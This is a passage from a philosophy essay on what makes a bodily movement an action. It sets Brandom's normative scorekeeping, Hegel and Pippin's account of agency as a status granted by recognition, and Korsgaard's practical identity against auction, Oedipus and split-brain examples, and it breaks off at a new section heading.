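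The auctioneer makes the same entry in the first three rows because he has the same evidence each time. But Brandom's definition depends on what Vera acknowledged, and she acknowledged nothing in the first row.

Her word isn't final either. In the last row she acknowledged a commitment by raising her arm, and she can't undo that by saying "I didn't bid" afterwards. The same words would have been true after the cramp. Because Brandom allows the performance itself to be the acknowledgement, he can explain how a person's later testimony about what she did may be false, which a theory that relied on her word alone could not do.

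The bidding row involves two commitments that are easy to confuse. The first is Vera's practical commitment to raise her arm and so to bid, which she could have dropped a second earlier without penalty. The second is her commitment to pay, which she owes to the auction house and can't drop, so it is much more like a promise. The house could impose the second commitment even on someone with a cramp, if its rules were harsh enough, but as with the fall from Geach's palm tree, liability wouldn't show that the person had done anything.

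The auctioneer relies on his own commitments when he infers "she is bidding" from "her arm went up". He assumes that people in the third row know the rules, that Vera has no friends by the door and that her shoulder is healthy. His inference is fair, but it has the same structure as the one about the match. The bystander, who believes that Vera has a cramp, can't draw the auctioneer's conclusion unless he also believes that she brought on the cramp in order to bid.

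Brandom says that we can explain talk of commitments only by talk of how it is *proper* to attribute them, and he doesn't identify a person's commitments with those that people actually attribute to her. Critics suspect that this explanation is circular. *Constructing Commitment. Brandom's Pragmatist Take on Rule-Following* (Kiesselbach 2012) defends him against that charge. In any case, scorekeepers accept that their own entries can be wrong. When the auctioneer hears about the cramp, he will conclude that Vera never bid, not that she was bidding until he found out.

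### "She bid on a forgery"

Suppose that Vera did bid, and that the landscape is a forged Corot. The bystander, an art expert, can report what she did in two ways. He can say that she bid on a picture because she believed it was a Corot, which she would accept, or that she bid on a forgery, which she wouldn't. A report of a belief is *de dicto* if it gives the content in terms the believer would accept, and *de re* if it picks out what the belief is about in the reporter's own terms. The expert's *de re* report would be "She believed, of a forgery, that it was a Corot." He attributes to Vera the belief that the picture is a Corot, but he himself takes responsibility for calling it a forgery.

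In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom uses reports of both kinds to explain action. Nicole, out hunting, wants to shoot a deer and shoots a cow, mistaking it for one. We can explain why she fired, and what she was trying to do, by citing her desire and her belief in her own terms. But to explain why she did what she did, which was to shoot a *cow*, we have to say that she believed, of a cow, that it was a deer.

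Davidson had already made much of this point with his example of a man who, by flipping a switch, alerts a prowler he knows nothing about. Brandom adds that the further descriptions of an action rest on what the describer believes. A second bystander who thinks the Corot is genuine will deny that Vera bid on a forgery, although he and the expert are talking about the same arm movement.

W. V. Quine noticed a complication in a story about a man who takes one person for two. Suppose Vera saw this canvas a month ago, unframed and filthy, in a forger's workshop, and doesn't recognise it now. The expert can then truly say that she believes of this picture that it is a Corot, and also that she believes of it that it is a fake. Vera isn't irrational, because she has never put the two beliefs together. But only one of them helps to explain why she bid, and we can't tell which unless we know how the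 picture looks to her in the saleroom. Reports in the expert's terms seem to explain her action only with help from reports in her own. Brandom himself holds that every *de re* report must have a true *de dicto* report behind it.

This suggests how much depends on the attributor. The expert and the second bystander disagree about *which* action took place, in that one accepts a description that the other rejects, but they agree that Vera acted. She acknowledged a commitment to bid on the picture in front of her, and discovering who painted it would not make her movement a cramp instead of a bid.

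An attributor's beliefs about Vera herself are different, because if they are wrong, he may also be wrong about whether she acted at all. The auctioneer's verdict on that question, for example, depends on what he believes about her shoulder.

Whether Vera acted doesn't seem to depend on any particular person's score, but it may still depend on there being a practice of keeping score. A spectator's opinion doesn't determine whether a chess move is legal, but without the game there would be no legal moves. In the same way, on Brandom's view, if nobody had ever asked anyone for reasons, nothing Vera did could have amounted to acknowledging a commitment. This constitutive dependence is easier to believe than the claim that a cramp can become a bid because everyone in the room mistakes it for one. It also gives the right result for the woman alone on the mountain path, because in raising her arm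 she acknowledges a commitment to shade her eyes, whether or not anyone is there to record it.

A capacity theorist may think this account leaves most of her view intact. Perhaps Vera needed other people to become able to commit herself, but once she is able, whether she acted seems to depend on whether she exercised that ability. Brandom would answer that a commitment is a standing among people who can hold one another to things, so we could not describe the ability to commit oneself without mentioning them.

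Simonelli raises a related worry, which he finds in critics of Brandom such as John McDowell. Brandom describes the mind entirely from the position of a scorekeeper, who takes *others* to think and know things. But when Vera wonders whether to go to five hundred pounds, she is making up her mind, not recording what someone is committed to. Simonelli's remedy is to pair each of Brandom's statuses with one that describes the agent's own powers. He matches what a person is entitled to do with what she is *able* to do, and what she is committed to doing with what she *can't help* doing. These can differ in ordinary life, since someone who can't stop at one Pringle is under no obligation to eat another. Simonelli works out his proposal mainly for perception, where he thinks the two sets of statuses coincide. If something similar holds for action, an account of it has to describe the agent's abilities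 as well as the score.

### Habits and skills

A dealer who has been going to auctions for thirty years bids by tilting her catalogue. She does it while talking to someone, slightly earlier when a rival seems keen and slightly later when he seems to be losing interest, and if you asked her afterwards how many times she had bid, she might have to think about it. It would be odd to deny that these bids are her actions, but also odd to say that before each one she acknowledged a commitment and then moved her wrist in response.

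In *Norms and Habits*, Levine objects, roughly, that Brandom's theory is "two-ply" because it joins a rational capacity to acknowledge commitments to a non-rational capacity to respond to them reliably. Levine would replace this with a coupling, or potential coupling, of a capacity for practical reasoning with a capacity to act on habits and bodily skills. He also thinks that Brandom's account of the social side of action is too narrow. For Brandom, action is social because the practice of giving and asking for reasons gives our commitments their content. Levine wants habits and skills to be social as well, which he sees as a return to an older kind of pragmatism.

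The dealer poses two separate difficulties for Brandom. First, nothing seems to come before the tilt of the catalogue that could count as her committing herself. Second, the tilt doesn't look merely triggered, because her timing is intelligent and the intelligence seems to be in the way she moves.

Brandom has a good reply to the first. On his account, the performance may itself *be* the acknowledgement, so the acknowledgement need not come earlier. Nor must the agent have reasoned beforehand. She can vindicate what she did by producing suitable reasoning later, as long as reasoning *could* have led her to such a commitment. The dealer's commitment may therefore be implicit in her readiness to answer when someone asks why she bid. "It was still cheap at that price" would be a good enough answer, even if she hadn't thought of those words until then.

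But a readiness to give reasons can't be quite enough. Suppose a cramp makes Vera's arm shoot up, she likes the price, and when the auctioneer looks at her she says, "Yes, I've always wanted a Corot." She has given an excellent reason for bidding, and she means to stand by the bid. Perhaps she has now bid by saying so, but the cramp still raised her arm. The dealer is different because her movement depended on her reasons at the time. If a colleague had whispered that the picture was a forgery, she would have left the catalogue in her lap, whereas Vera's arm would have gone up anyway.

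If this is the right way to repair the reply, it means accepting much of Levine's second point. At least in skilled action, the disposition that turns a commitment into a movement can't be a brute response like a thermostat's, because it has to be open to reasons during the movement. Brandom could accept this and keep his comparison with perception. A practised birdwatcher sees that a bird is a goshawk without inferring it, but she will stop trusting her eyes if she hears that someone has been putting out decoys. Levine speaks of a *potential* coupling between reasoning and skill, so he too needs to explain what makes an unreflective movement one that reasoning could have influenced. Their views on this may be closer than the phrase "two-ply" suggests.

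They disagree more about whether habits are themselves social. The dealer presumably learned to tilt her catalogue from older dealers, and the tilt works as a bid only because auctioneers know how to read it. But the first fact concerns how she acquired the habit, and the second concerns which action the tilt is. If she had invented the gesture herself and no auctioneer had ever noticed it, she would have failed to bid but would still have tilted her catalogue.

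## Action as a status granted by recognition: Hegel and Pippin

Brandom has also found much of this picture in G. W. F. Hegel, who wrote about action mainly in the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807) and the *Philosophy of Right* (1820). Hegel often writes about *recognition*, which is roughly treating someone as a being who can demand answers from others and owes them answers in return. He thinks recognition has to be mutual to be worth having. In the *Phenomenology*, a master forces a servant to recognise him but gains very little, because he regards the servant as hardly more than a thing, and a thing can't confirm that he is free. Some readers think Hegel explained agency itself by recognition, while others think recognition has a much smaller role in his account of agency.

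Hegel distinguishes a person's *Tat*, or deed, from her *Handlung*, or action. Her deed is everything she brings about by acting, including what she never foresaw. Her *Handlung* is only the part of the deed that she knew about and had as her purpose. Hegel says the will has a right to accept responsibility for the *Handlung* alone, because outside forces can drive what she did on to "remote and alien consequences". She is still responsible in one sense for the whole deed, since she brought it about, but it doesn't follow that we can impute all of it to her.

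*Handlung* is narrower than the English word "action", so it is safer to keep the German. A man who turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar has acted, and alerting the burglar is part of his deed but not part of his *Handlung*.

### Oedipus

Oedipus quarrels with an old man on the road and kills him. Later he marries the widowed queen of Thebes. The old man was his father and the queen is his mother, but Oedipus did not know this. When he finds out, in Sophocles' *Oedipus the King*, he treats himself as a parricide and puts out his eyes. Hegel thinks this attitude was typical of the heroes of ancient tragedy, who had not yet learned to separate the deed from the *Handlung* (action) and so took responsibility for the whole deed.

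A modern court might well convict Oedipus of killing the man who insulted him, since he meant to strike him, but not of killing his father. Both descriptions are true of the same blow, but on the modern view he has to answer only for the first.

The change greatly affects what Oedipus is guilty of, but the blow was his action by either standard. Even a deed in Hegel's broad sense has to start from something the person does, because Hegel describes it as the alteration that the subject's action sets going. If a cramp had thrown out Oedipus's arm and knocked the old man off a cliff, an ancient hero might have felt polluted by the death, but the distinction between *Tat* and *Handlung* would not have applied. Like the accordion effect, it applies only once someone has acted.

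### Who gets to describe the deed

In *Some Post-Davidsonian Elements of Hegel's Theory of Agency*, Brandom (2011) uses Davidson to explain the distinction. The *Tat* is an event under all its descriptions, and the *Handlung* is the same event under the descriptions that make it intentional. Suppose a woman buys a bond from a company that goes bankrupt a week later. Her *Handlung* was buying that company's bond, while her *Tat* also includes buying a bond that was about to become worthless.

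Brandom goes beyond Davidson by giving different people authority over the two kinds of description. The woman has special authority over the intentional ones, which figure in practical reasoning that she endorses. By acting, she in effect asks other people to recognise her as responsible under those descriptions. But the purchase is a public event, and anyone can say what else it was. She can't veto "you threw away your savings" just because she never planned to. Brandom concludes that the content of what she did comes out of a process in which neither she nor the community decides alone.

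This changes how we should think about success and failure. On Brandom's reading of Hegel, every action involves both a unity and a mismatch between purpose and consequences, however well it goes. Brandom contrasts this with "vulgar" success and failure, the familiar sense in which an action either achieves its purpose or doesn't. If the bond pays exactly what the woman hoped, her purchase will still have countless effects she never planned. Yet her purpose and the consequences concern the same purchase, even if she loses everything.

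Brandom also notes that most of the actions we care about take time. A host might plan to serve fish, find that it has gone off, make omelettes instead, and move everyone into the garden when the kitchen gets too hot. Her plan has changed twice since the afternoon, but looking back at midnight we may say the evening revealed that she had wanted all along to have these friends together, and that the fish was a detail. Hegel has separate words for the purpose with which someone sets out (*Vorsatz*) and the intention that her deed as a whole expresses (*Absicht*), and Brandom thinks Hegel needs both.

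I doubt that the community's "authority" is the same in every case. When people say that the woman bought a worthless bond, they are right because the company collapsed. They have authority only as witnesses, since the bond would have been just as worthless if nobody had noticed. Insults are different, because how a remark strikes the people who hear it may well help to make it an insult. Brandom's claim that the agent and the community together produce the content of an action fits the insult much better than the bond.

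Brandom keeps Davidson's condition that an event is an action because it is intentional under some description, and the agent has authority over those descriptions. The community adds further descriptions of what she did, but it doesn't supply the first one. Hegel sometimes makes stronger claims. Brandom quotes his remark in the *Phenomenology* that it is "the fact that it is recognized that makes the deed a reality". Robert Pippin relies much more on remarks like this than Brandom does.

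### The poem that turned out badly

Pippin argues in *Hegel's Practical Philosophy* (2008) that an agent's own statement of her intention is provisional. Timothy Brownlee's review of the book highlights a passage in which Pippin compares expressing an intention to making a pledge. Until the agent starts to carry out the pledge, it remains partly open, even to her, what it amounts to and how far anyone should believe it.

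Pippin's best example is someone who sets out to write a poem and produces a flat one. On his reading of Hegel, the flat poem expresses perfectly well what her plan turned out to be, and to ask for a better poem is to ask for a different plan. She will be tempted to say that she had a fine poem in her head and couldn't find the words for it, but that would be flattering herself. Pippin says much the same about Marlon Brando's character in *On the Waterfront*, who complains that he could have been somebody. Pippin's reply is that he is somebody, namely the man who wasted his talent as a boxer by throwing a fight for money.

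Pippin says that in the vast majority of cases people intend something definite and do it, and others take them to have done just that. He denies that an intention comes into existence after the deed, or that other people create it by backwards causation. He also allows that a person has some authority about whether she has resolved to do something, and about what she takes herself to have resolved. But her word doesn't settle whether she has really resolved or is only fantasising, how committed she is, or what she has in fact decided.

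A manager might criticise a junior colleague's work in front of the whole office and say sincerely that he was trying to help her, while the others say that he humiliated her. If he publicly criticises three more people over the next month, when private criticism would have been more useful, it becomes reasonable to doubt that he was ever trying to help, and he may begin to doubt it himself. Pippin holds that in such cases we should consider what else a person does as well as how sincerely he speaks.

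But the manager's later conduct is *evidence* of his motive on the first day. Whether he humiliated her in front of the office, however, probably does depend on how the people there took it, so their reception helps to make that description true. Pippin's view that others help to settle what someone did seems right about the humiliation. It seems right about the manager's motive only in the sense that others may be better judges of it than he is.

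### Agents, citizens and professors

Pippin's boldest claim is that for Hegel being an agent is "an achieved social status", like being a citizen or a professor, and results from people's attitudes of mutual recognition. The requirements for being an agent have varied between communities over history, and in Pippin's view no community has been mistaken about them, because there is "no truth-maker or fact of the matter".

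Pippin takes his examples from the history of philosophy. Ancient authors don't seem to have had the idea that Christian thinkers called the will. British philosophers of the eighteenth century gave the passions a central place, and Kant described agency as above all the capacity to obey pure practical reason. Pippin thinks we should ask how each community came to organise the status of an agent as it did, whereas a capacity theorist will want to know which view was right. He still holds that some ways of organising that status are worse than others, because a community's idea of an agent may contain conflicting ideals that put it under strain. He thinks the modern idea of separate individuals with special causal powers inside their minds has a defect of this kind.

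According to *Recognition Within the Limits of Reason* (Ingram, 2010), recognition on this account is a condition of experiencing oneself as a free individual who is accountable to reason, not of having a self at all, since children are aware of themselves well before they have the skills and opportunities of rational agents. Pippin also thinks that agency comes in degrees. A man may march up and down in front of a reviewing stand knowing what he is doing, voluntarily, and because he has concluded that he ought to. But if the practice of parading no longer makes sense within the life he and others lead, Pippin says, the parading isn't fully *his*. He concedes that on a minimal conception of agency we might still call it an action, since it is unlike a natural event.

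Whether others settle *which action* someone performed is a separate question from whether they settle *that she is an agent*. One could think that an auction's conventions help to make a raised arm a bid rather than a wave, but that the woman who raised it would be an agent whatever anyone thought of her. One could also think that a community confers the status of agent on someone without settling which actions she then performs, just as a university makes someone a professor by appointing her but doesn't thereby make the symbols on her blackboard a valid proof.

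Neither view tells us whether a particular motion was an action. When Vera's shoulder cramps at the auction, she still has the status of an agent, but her arm has gone up by itself. Pippin excludes the cramp with familiar conditions, such as that an action must be intentional under some description and that we can ask the agent why she is doing it. He presents the social condition as something Hegel *adds* to these. This is reasonable if the aim is to understand a free life, which is Pippin's real subject. But it means that the status thesis can be true while something else explains the difference between raising an arm and having it rise.

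### What actually moved the agent

Knowles (2011), reviewing *Hegel's Practical Philosophy*, thinks Pippin makes too much of the fact that we sometimes discover only later what we were doing. Knowles points out that, as he types, he knows he is finishing a review of Pippin's book. He could be wrong about his intentions on some other occasion, but knowledge doesn't have to be infallible.

Knowles also thinks that explanations of action are causal. If he tells a fellow traveller "I'm going to Hereford to buy a bull", he may have many wishes and beliefs at the time, and he is saying which purpose is moving him. The case of Larry at the barber's raises the same problem. Pippin reads Hegel as rejecting causal explanations of action, but Knowles replies that Hegel accepted them in a loose sense. Knowles quotes the *Philosophy of Right* on the right of intention, where Hegel says that the agent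 must have known the general character of his action and that it must have "been present all along in his subjective will". This is hard to reconcile with the view that intentions emerge only once the action is over.

Pippin can accept much of this, given what he says about the ordinary case. The difficulty comes when two motives could explain the same action. Suppose the traveller wanted the bull and also wanted a weekend away from his family. A year later his friends say that the trip was really about the weekend, and he comes to agree. If they are right, it is presumably because the prospect of the weekend got him onto the train. If nothing about him at the station made that true, I can't see what they could all be right about. Pippin could reply that the traveller's motives were muddled and that there was nothing more definite to find. I expect that is true of a fair number of trips,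 but it can't be true of all of them, or nobody could ever get someone's motives wrong.

Yeomans, in *Hegel's Philosophy of Action*, gives another reason to think that something has to link the agent to the act beforehand. Many readers hold that, for Hegel, we identify an agent's intention by looking back on what she did. Yeomans replies that her rational endorsement of the act can't be the only basis for this, since I can endorse other people's actions, or my own digestion, without having done either. Endorsement has to come with what he calls a productive relation between the agent and her action. He thinks Hegel has the resources to describe such a relation, mostly in the *Science of Logic*. If so, Hegel is closer to the capacity theorists than Pippin suggests.

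O'Connor (2011), in *Concrete Freedom and Other Problems*, objects that Pippin conflates having an intention with the later interpretation of what came of it. Pippin writes that nobody has "executed an intention successfully" unless others attribute to her the deed and the intention that she attributes to herself. O'Connor's worry is partly political, because he infers from this claim that if the majority declined to see dissenters as opposing its institutions, the dissenters might have to accept that they had never intended to.

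As it stands, this doesn't follow. If everyone takes a protest march for a street party, the marchers have failed to carry out their intention, but they did intend to protest. However, Pippin also writes that other people's reactions help to fix what "turned out to be a subject's intention", and a reader who takes those words literally will reach roughly the same conclusion as O'Connor.

Pippin raises a similar case himself, in which the authorities in an apartheid state call something a terrorist act and the people who did it call it legitimate resistance. He replies first that Hegel's account of carrying out an intention assumes a society in which people already recognise one another properly, and second that a society this unequal can be expected to break down under its own conflicting commitments. The first reply is sensible, but it narrows the thesis considerably, because other people's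 reception now helps to settle what I did only if they are the right people and stand in the right relation to me. Ingram thinks that even then the matter would never be finally settled, since further people might always challenge what I say I was doing. Perhaps we can accept this when the question is whether an act was terrorism or resistance. But the authorities and the resisters already agree that somebody did something, and neither side has to wait for later judgements to confirm it.

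### McDowell's objection

In *Towards a Reading of Hegel on Action in the 'Reason' Chapter* (2010), John McDowell criticises the idea that freedom is a status people achieve through mutual recognition. According to Pippin, McDowell finds the argument for it "unconvincing" and thinks it doesn't fit the general shape of Hegel's thought. He also thinks Pippin has misread Hegel on how the inner intention relates to the outer deed.

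Someone could agree with Pippin that agency is thoroughly social and still deny that it is a status granted by recognition. Agency might instead be like reading, to use a comparison of my own. Nobody could read without other people, because writing is a social practice and someone has to teach it. But a woman who can read doesn't lose that ability when everyone around her decides that she is illiterate. Pippin needs agency to be more like a professorship, which a person loses when her university lawfully dismisses her.

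A university can appoint a hopeless candidate by mistake, and she will still be a professor. But no institution could make a man in a deep coma an agent by treating him as one. It could give him rights, and others could act in his name, but he still wouldn't be doing anything. If we say that the status would be void in his case because he can't respond to reasons, then being an agent depends at least partly on a person's capacities.

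Pippin replied in 2018 and defended both of his interpretations, but he conceded that it was misleading to describe an agent as someone who is "taken to be one", because this makes recognition sound like a psychological exchange between individuals. For Hegel, he says, such statuses are institutional. He thinks it is even more misleading to call Hegel's position "constructivist".

If everybody on campus takes an impostor for a professor, he still isn't one, because nobody appointed him under the rules. An institutional account can therefore allow for mistakes about who has the status, which is harder for an account based on what individuals happen to think. The institutional account doesn't help with the man in the coma, though, because the problem there is what the institution itself can confer.

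Pippin also appeals to section 113 of the *Philosophy of Right*, where Hegel says that action has an "essential relation to the will of others". He notes that Hegel says nothing there about being able to make oneself *understood* to others, which would be a weaker requirement. He is right, but the phrase doesn't refer to a status that others confer either. An action might have an essential relation to the will of others simply because it affects them and they can object to it.

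The remark that there is no fact of the matter is harder to defend, and here Pippin challenges the opposing view. Someone might say that there had always been reasons for men and women to divide work without regard to sex, and that people eventually learned to see them. Pippin replies that anyone who says this must explain why people hadn't seen those reasons earlier, since liberal democracies had existed for centuries. He rates the chances of a good explanation as "slim and none".

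I think he is too pessimistic. The people with the most power to change the arrangement often benefited from it, so it is not surprising that they were slow to notice what was wrong with it. In any case, the example concerns what people have reason to do, and one could agree with Pippin about that and still hold that the women were agents all along. On his view, a community that denied some of its members the status of agent would not, strictly, be mistaken about any fact about them, and many readers will take that as a reason to reject the view.

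### Whether the later Hegel held it

Pippin also has to show that the view is Hegel's. Several well-known scholars, including Jürgen Habermas, have held that Hegel dropped his early idea of recognition between persons by the time he wrote about politics. Pippin disagrees and says the *Philosophy of Right* gives "an account of successful recognition". Brownlee agrees with him that the later book is consistent with the earlier idea, but finds too little evidence that recognition is the book's central task. Brownlee says that if Hegel meant it to be central, he did "a very poor job indeed" of spelling this out.

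Part of the problem is that Hegel uses "recognise" in more than one sense. When he says that the will should recognise as valid only what it sees to be good, he is talking about a person's attitude to the norms and institutions around her, not about two people recognising each other. Brownlee finds recognition between persons only in scattered places in the *Philosophy of Right*, such as the discussion of civil society. He thinks the concept of *right* does more to organise the book, and that Pippin's account works better as a reconstruction of what Hegel could have said. Hegel's authority therefore gives the view little support, but that is not much of a criticism if we only want to know whether the view is true.

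Brownlee also doubts the view itself. Before Hegel discusses the family, civil society and the state, he discusses people as *persons*, who have rights, and as *subjects*, who answer for what they do. Pippin regards these as abstractions from people's actual social roles. Brownlee accepts that persons and subjects become real only in communities of the right sort, and that we owe the concepts to a particular history. But he thinks "person" and "subject" are different kinds of concepts from "father", "co-worker" or "citizen", because Hegel uses them to argue that modern institutions are legitimate. We can ask whether being a citizen of some state respects someone as a subject, but it would be odd to ask the reverse.

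## Action as the expression of a practical identity: Korsgaard

Christine Korsgaard, a Harvard philosopher who defends a version of Kant's ethics, considers roles such as parent and citizen as important as Pippin does, but for a different reason. She thinks a role gives people reasons to act only if they value themselves as the person who has it. Others may have put them in the role and may hold them to it, but whether they treat it as a source of reasons is up to them.

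A role that someone values in this way is one of her practical identities, and Korsgaard thinks people find their lives worth living under such descriptions. Carlsmith's *Choice and Practical Identity in Korsgaard's Ethics* points out that Korsgaard applies the term very widely, to professions, relationships, citizenship, religions and causes. Most people have a jumble of these identities, which sometimes require conflicting actions.

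### From an impulse to an action

Suppose the bidding at Vera's auction has passed the limit she set herself, and she feels a strong urge to raise her arm again. Korsgaard would say she has an *incentive*, because the picture strikes her as something to bid for. A creature without self-consciousness would just respond to the urge, but Vera can notice it, and then it no longer settles what she will do. Korsgaard calls this separation from the urge *reflective distance*. Vera now has to decide whether the urge is a reason to bid, and its strength determines her answer only if she allows it to.

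Her answer depends on who she takes herself to be. Vera is a collector, but also a mother who has saved for her daughter's education. If she bids as a collector, she endorses the urge and commits herself to something like a rule that, in circumstances like these, a picture this good is worth going over the limit. If she decides that no mother in her position could spend the money, she rejects the urge and obligates herself not to bid. This process is *reflective endorsement*. In *The Activity of Reason* (2009), Korsgaard defines a reason as a ground of belief or action that the person herself has endorsed.

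Vera doesn't have to say any of this to herself. Voluntary movement is conscious, but Korsgaard remarks in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* that we are usually thinking about something else when we move. Vera also doesn't choose her identities once and for all. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Korsgaard says that whenever she lets her roles govern her will, "I affirm once again that I am them."

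Once Vera has endorsed the urge, the movement of her arm belongs to her as a whole. *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (Korsgaard 2008) contrasts two pictures of how this might work. On the "Combat Model", which Korsgaard finds in Hume, reason and passion are forces that fight for control of the person. On the "Constitutional Model", which she finds in Plato and Kant, they have different jobs, like the offices of a state. Desire makes proposals and reason decides whether to adopt them.

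*Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* (Garnett 2011) illustrates the second model with an example from foreign policy. If a Canadian pundit demands that Iran stop developing nuclear technology, only the pundit has demanded it, but if Canada's foreign minister does so, Canada has demanded it, because its constitution authorises the minister to speak for the country as a whole. Similarly, if the urge to bid sends Vera's arm up without her assent, a force in her has raised it, but if she assents, Vera has raised it.

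This seems to describe Davidson's original climber well, since his wish to be rid of the weight opened his hands without his deciding to let go. It also shows how Korsgaard differs from Davidson. In *The Normative Constitution of Agency* (2014), she contrasts a "naturalistic" conception, on which someone is an agent when certain of his mental states cause his movements, with a "normative" one, on which he makes himself an agent by following certain principles.

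But the climber whose decision to let go unnerves him is as hard a case for Korsgaard as for Brandom, even if he decided to let go because he thinks of himself as a survivor. In political terms, the government has approved a measure, but a riot has then brought about the same result. Korsgaard will want to say that the movement did not issue from him in the way an action does, but "issue from" then needs as much explanation as Davidson's "in the right way".

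Korsgaard's reply would probably draw on Kant's idea that we can regard ourselves from two standpoints. From the theoretical standpoint we explain and predict what people do, and from the practical standpoint we decide what to do and justify it. Korsgaard holds that we can distinguish actions from mere behaviour only from the practical standpoint. She leaves it to neurologists to explain what causes the parts of a mind to work together. Yet a week later, the climber who decided to let go might ask whether he let go or lost his grip. By then he is trying to find out what happened, not deciding what to do, and it is hard to see how he could find out without asking what caused his hands to open.

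### Why an agent needs principles

Korsgaard thinks that anyone who acts is already committed to certain principles. *Constitutivism and the virtues* (2019) describes her view as being that an agent is "autonomously efficacious", and each half of that phrase implies a principle. Garnett's explanation starts from Korsgaard's claim that to act is to make yourself the cause of some end. If Vera has the end of owning the picture but takes no steps towards getting it, she isn't making herself the *cause* of anything. She has violated Kant's hypothetical imperative, the requirement to take the means to our ends. If the urge alone moves her arm, then *she* isn't the cause. Korsgaard thinks that to avoid this, Vera must follow Kant's categorical imperative, the requirement to act only on maxims (roughly, plans to do a certain thing for a certain end) that we could will as universal laws.

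At this stage, this requirement is much weaker than a demand to be moral. Korsgaard separates the categorical imperative from what she calls the moral law, which requires us to act only on maxims that all rational beings could act on together in a workable system of cooperation. A man whose principle is to do whatever he most wants also has a universal principle. The categorical imperative requires only that if Vera counts the picture's quality as a reason to bid now, she count it as a reason in all relevantly similar cases. Even this commitment is provisional, because she may come across an exception she hadn't thought of.

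In *Universality and the Reflective Self* (1996), Thomas Nagel asks why the reflective self has to decide anything, instead of just watching what the unreflective self does, and why it must look for reasons that are general. Korsgaard has a good answer to the first question, which is that choosing not to act is itself a kind of action. If Vera sits back to see whether the urge will raise her arm, she has chosen to let it.

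Korsgaard answers the second question with her argument against what she calls particularistic willing. A man who wills this way acts on one desire now and another later, and none of his choices commits him to anything on another occasion. When a person with a principle has conflicting desires, she can regard the choice between them as her own, because she regards the principle as expressing who she is. The man has no principle to identify with, so he can only identify with whichever desire he is acting on. When that desire goes, nothing is left of him that could be the author of the next movement, and so he is, in Korsgaard's words, "a mere heap" of unrelated impulses.

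Garnett doubts that the choice is so stark, and uses an example from Frankfurt to show why. A mother concludes that she has most reason to give up her child for adoption. When the time comes, she can't bring herself to sign the papers, and she sides with her desire to keep the child, although she hasn't changed her mind about the reasons. She wants to be moved by this desire, for this child, and needn't think that other mothers should be moved similarly. Garnett compares her to a child who wants his own blanket and would refuse an identical one.

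Korsgaard could say that the mother treated her love as a reason and would have to do so again if everything were exactly the same. But then almost any choice meets the requirement. If the requirement is stronger, the mother fails it, yet she still kept her child. Garnett also points out that a person can step back from a principle, just as she can from a desire, and ask whether it is merely one more force at work in her. In practice, most people stop reflecting at some point and act on whatever they still identify with, which may be a principle or a desire.

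### Other animals

Korsgaard thinks other animals act, which makes her view easier to believe than Brandom's. According to Carlsmith's summary of her later work, animals respond to incentives on the basis of principles, as we do, but their principles are their instincts, which they have no part in choosing. Korsgaard describes an animal stalking her prey. The animal is attending to the smell of the prey and the grass under her feet and isn't thinking about herself or her stalking, but in a practical sense she "knows exactly what she is doing".

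This concession is sensible, but it means that practical identity can't distinguish actions from other motions in general, and at most does so for human beings. A cat doesn't value herself under any description, so she has no practical identity, but her leap onto the auctioneer's desk is still something she does. Korsgaard can say more generally that a movement is an action if it comes from the principles that make the creature the agent it is, whether these are instincts or principles it has chosen. But for the cat this is a capacity account, because it refers only to how she works and not to what anyone endorses.

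Some human actions also resemble the cat's. A man who catches a glass as it rolls off a table has done something, but it would be a stretch to link this to a description under which he values himself. Perhaps he acts in such moments as other animals do. Korsgaard may not want to say this, because she thinks self-consciousness has freed us from the control of instinct. She could say instead that he would have let the glass fall if he had seen a reason to, and that this is enough for tacit endorsement. That reply is reasonable, but it relies more on his responsiveness to reasons than on his practical identity.

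### One body and one life

If an action must come from the person as a whole, there has to be such a whole. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) seems to cast doubt on whether there is one. Parfit argued that a person's existence just consists in the existence of a brain and body and a series of connected physical and mental events. On his view, there is no deeper fact that makes me the same person as the one who will wake up in my bed tomorrow.

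Korsgaard is willing to suppose that Parfit is right about this, but she replies that each of us still has practical reasons to regard herself as a single agent. She begins with what makes someone one person even at a single moment. Parfit had discussed patients whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerves joining the two halves of the brain. In some experiments each half seems unaware of what the other is doing, and one patient's hands worked against each other, one pushing at his wife while the other tried to hug her. Korsgaard asks us to imagine that the halves of our own brains disagree about what to do, and that each sends its own orders to the limbs. Neither half would succeed. Her conclusion is that the need to act is what unifies a person at any one moment, since the two halves have to share a single body.

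Korsgaard's other reason comes from what it is like to deliberate. While Vera is choosing, she can't think of her choice as her strongest desire winning, even if that is what really happens, or she would just wait to see which one won. She has to think of herself as something over and above her desires that decides between them. Korsgaard says this requires only a principle or way of choosing that Vera regards as expressing herself, not a separate entity inside her.

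Korsgaard then extends the argument over time. If a succession of different agents were going to occupy your body, today's agent would need the help of the later ones, because friendships and careers take years. But Korsgaard thinks even this is misleading, because it assumes that today's agent has reasons of her own before she has considered the others. To be a collector now, Vera has to identify with the woman who will own the collection she is building next year. Korsgaard concludes that you are one continuing person "because you have one life to lead", which reverses the usual view that we lead one life because we are one person.

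Korsgaard compares a person to a state, whereas Parfit compares a person to a nation, which is nothing more than its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory. People who share a territory and a history become a state when they adopt a way of settling conflicts and give some of their members the authority to decide for all. This creates something that can act, without adding a mysterious extra object to the citizens. Korsgaard accepts that groups can be agents, and that with different technology the basic agent might not be a single human body. Nagel imagined people whom a machine would copy into new matter once a year after the age of thirty. Korsgaard would count such a series as one person, because it could carry out long plans. She wouldn't say the same of many copies existing at once, since they need not lead a common life. This difference may matter for artificial systems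 that run one trained character in many places.

Korsgaard shows that each person badly needs to act as a unified whole, but it doesn't follow that people always manage it. The man with the split brain is a difficult case for her. His pushing hand was aimed at his wife and had an obvious purpose, so its movement was nothing like a cramp. Yet if an action must come from the whole person, he neither pushed nor embraced her. Korsgaard might reply that there are agents of different sizes, and that each half of his brain acted for itself. That would explain why neither movement was a mere happening, but it would also mean that an action need not come from the whole person.

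She also uses the idea of authorship to explain which changes a person can survive. Philosophers writing about personal identity often tell stories about mad surgeons who alter someone's memories or character. Korsgaard suggests that these stories disturb us because the change comes from outside. If a woman takes a drug to overcome her cowardice because she really wants to be braver, she has changed herself and may still be the same person, but she might not be if a surgeon had done it to her without asking. Similarly, Korsgaard thinks that beliefs and desires we have arrived at or endorsed are more truly our own than those that have simply arisen in us.

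### When people act badly

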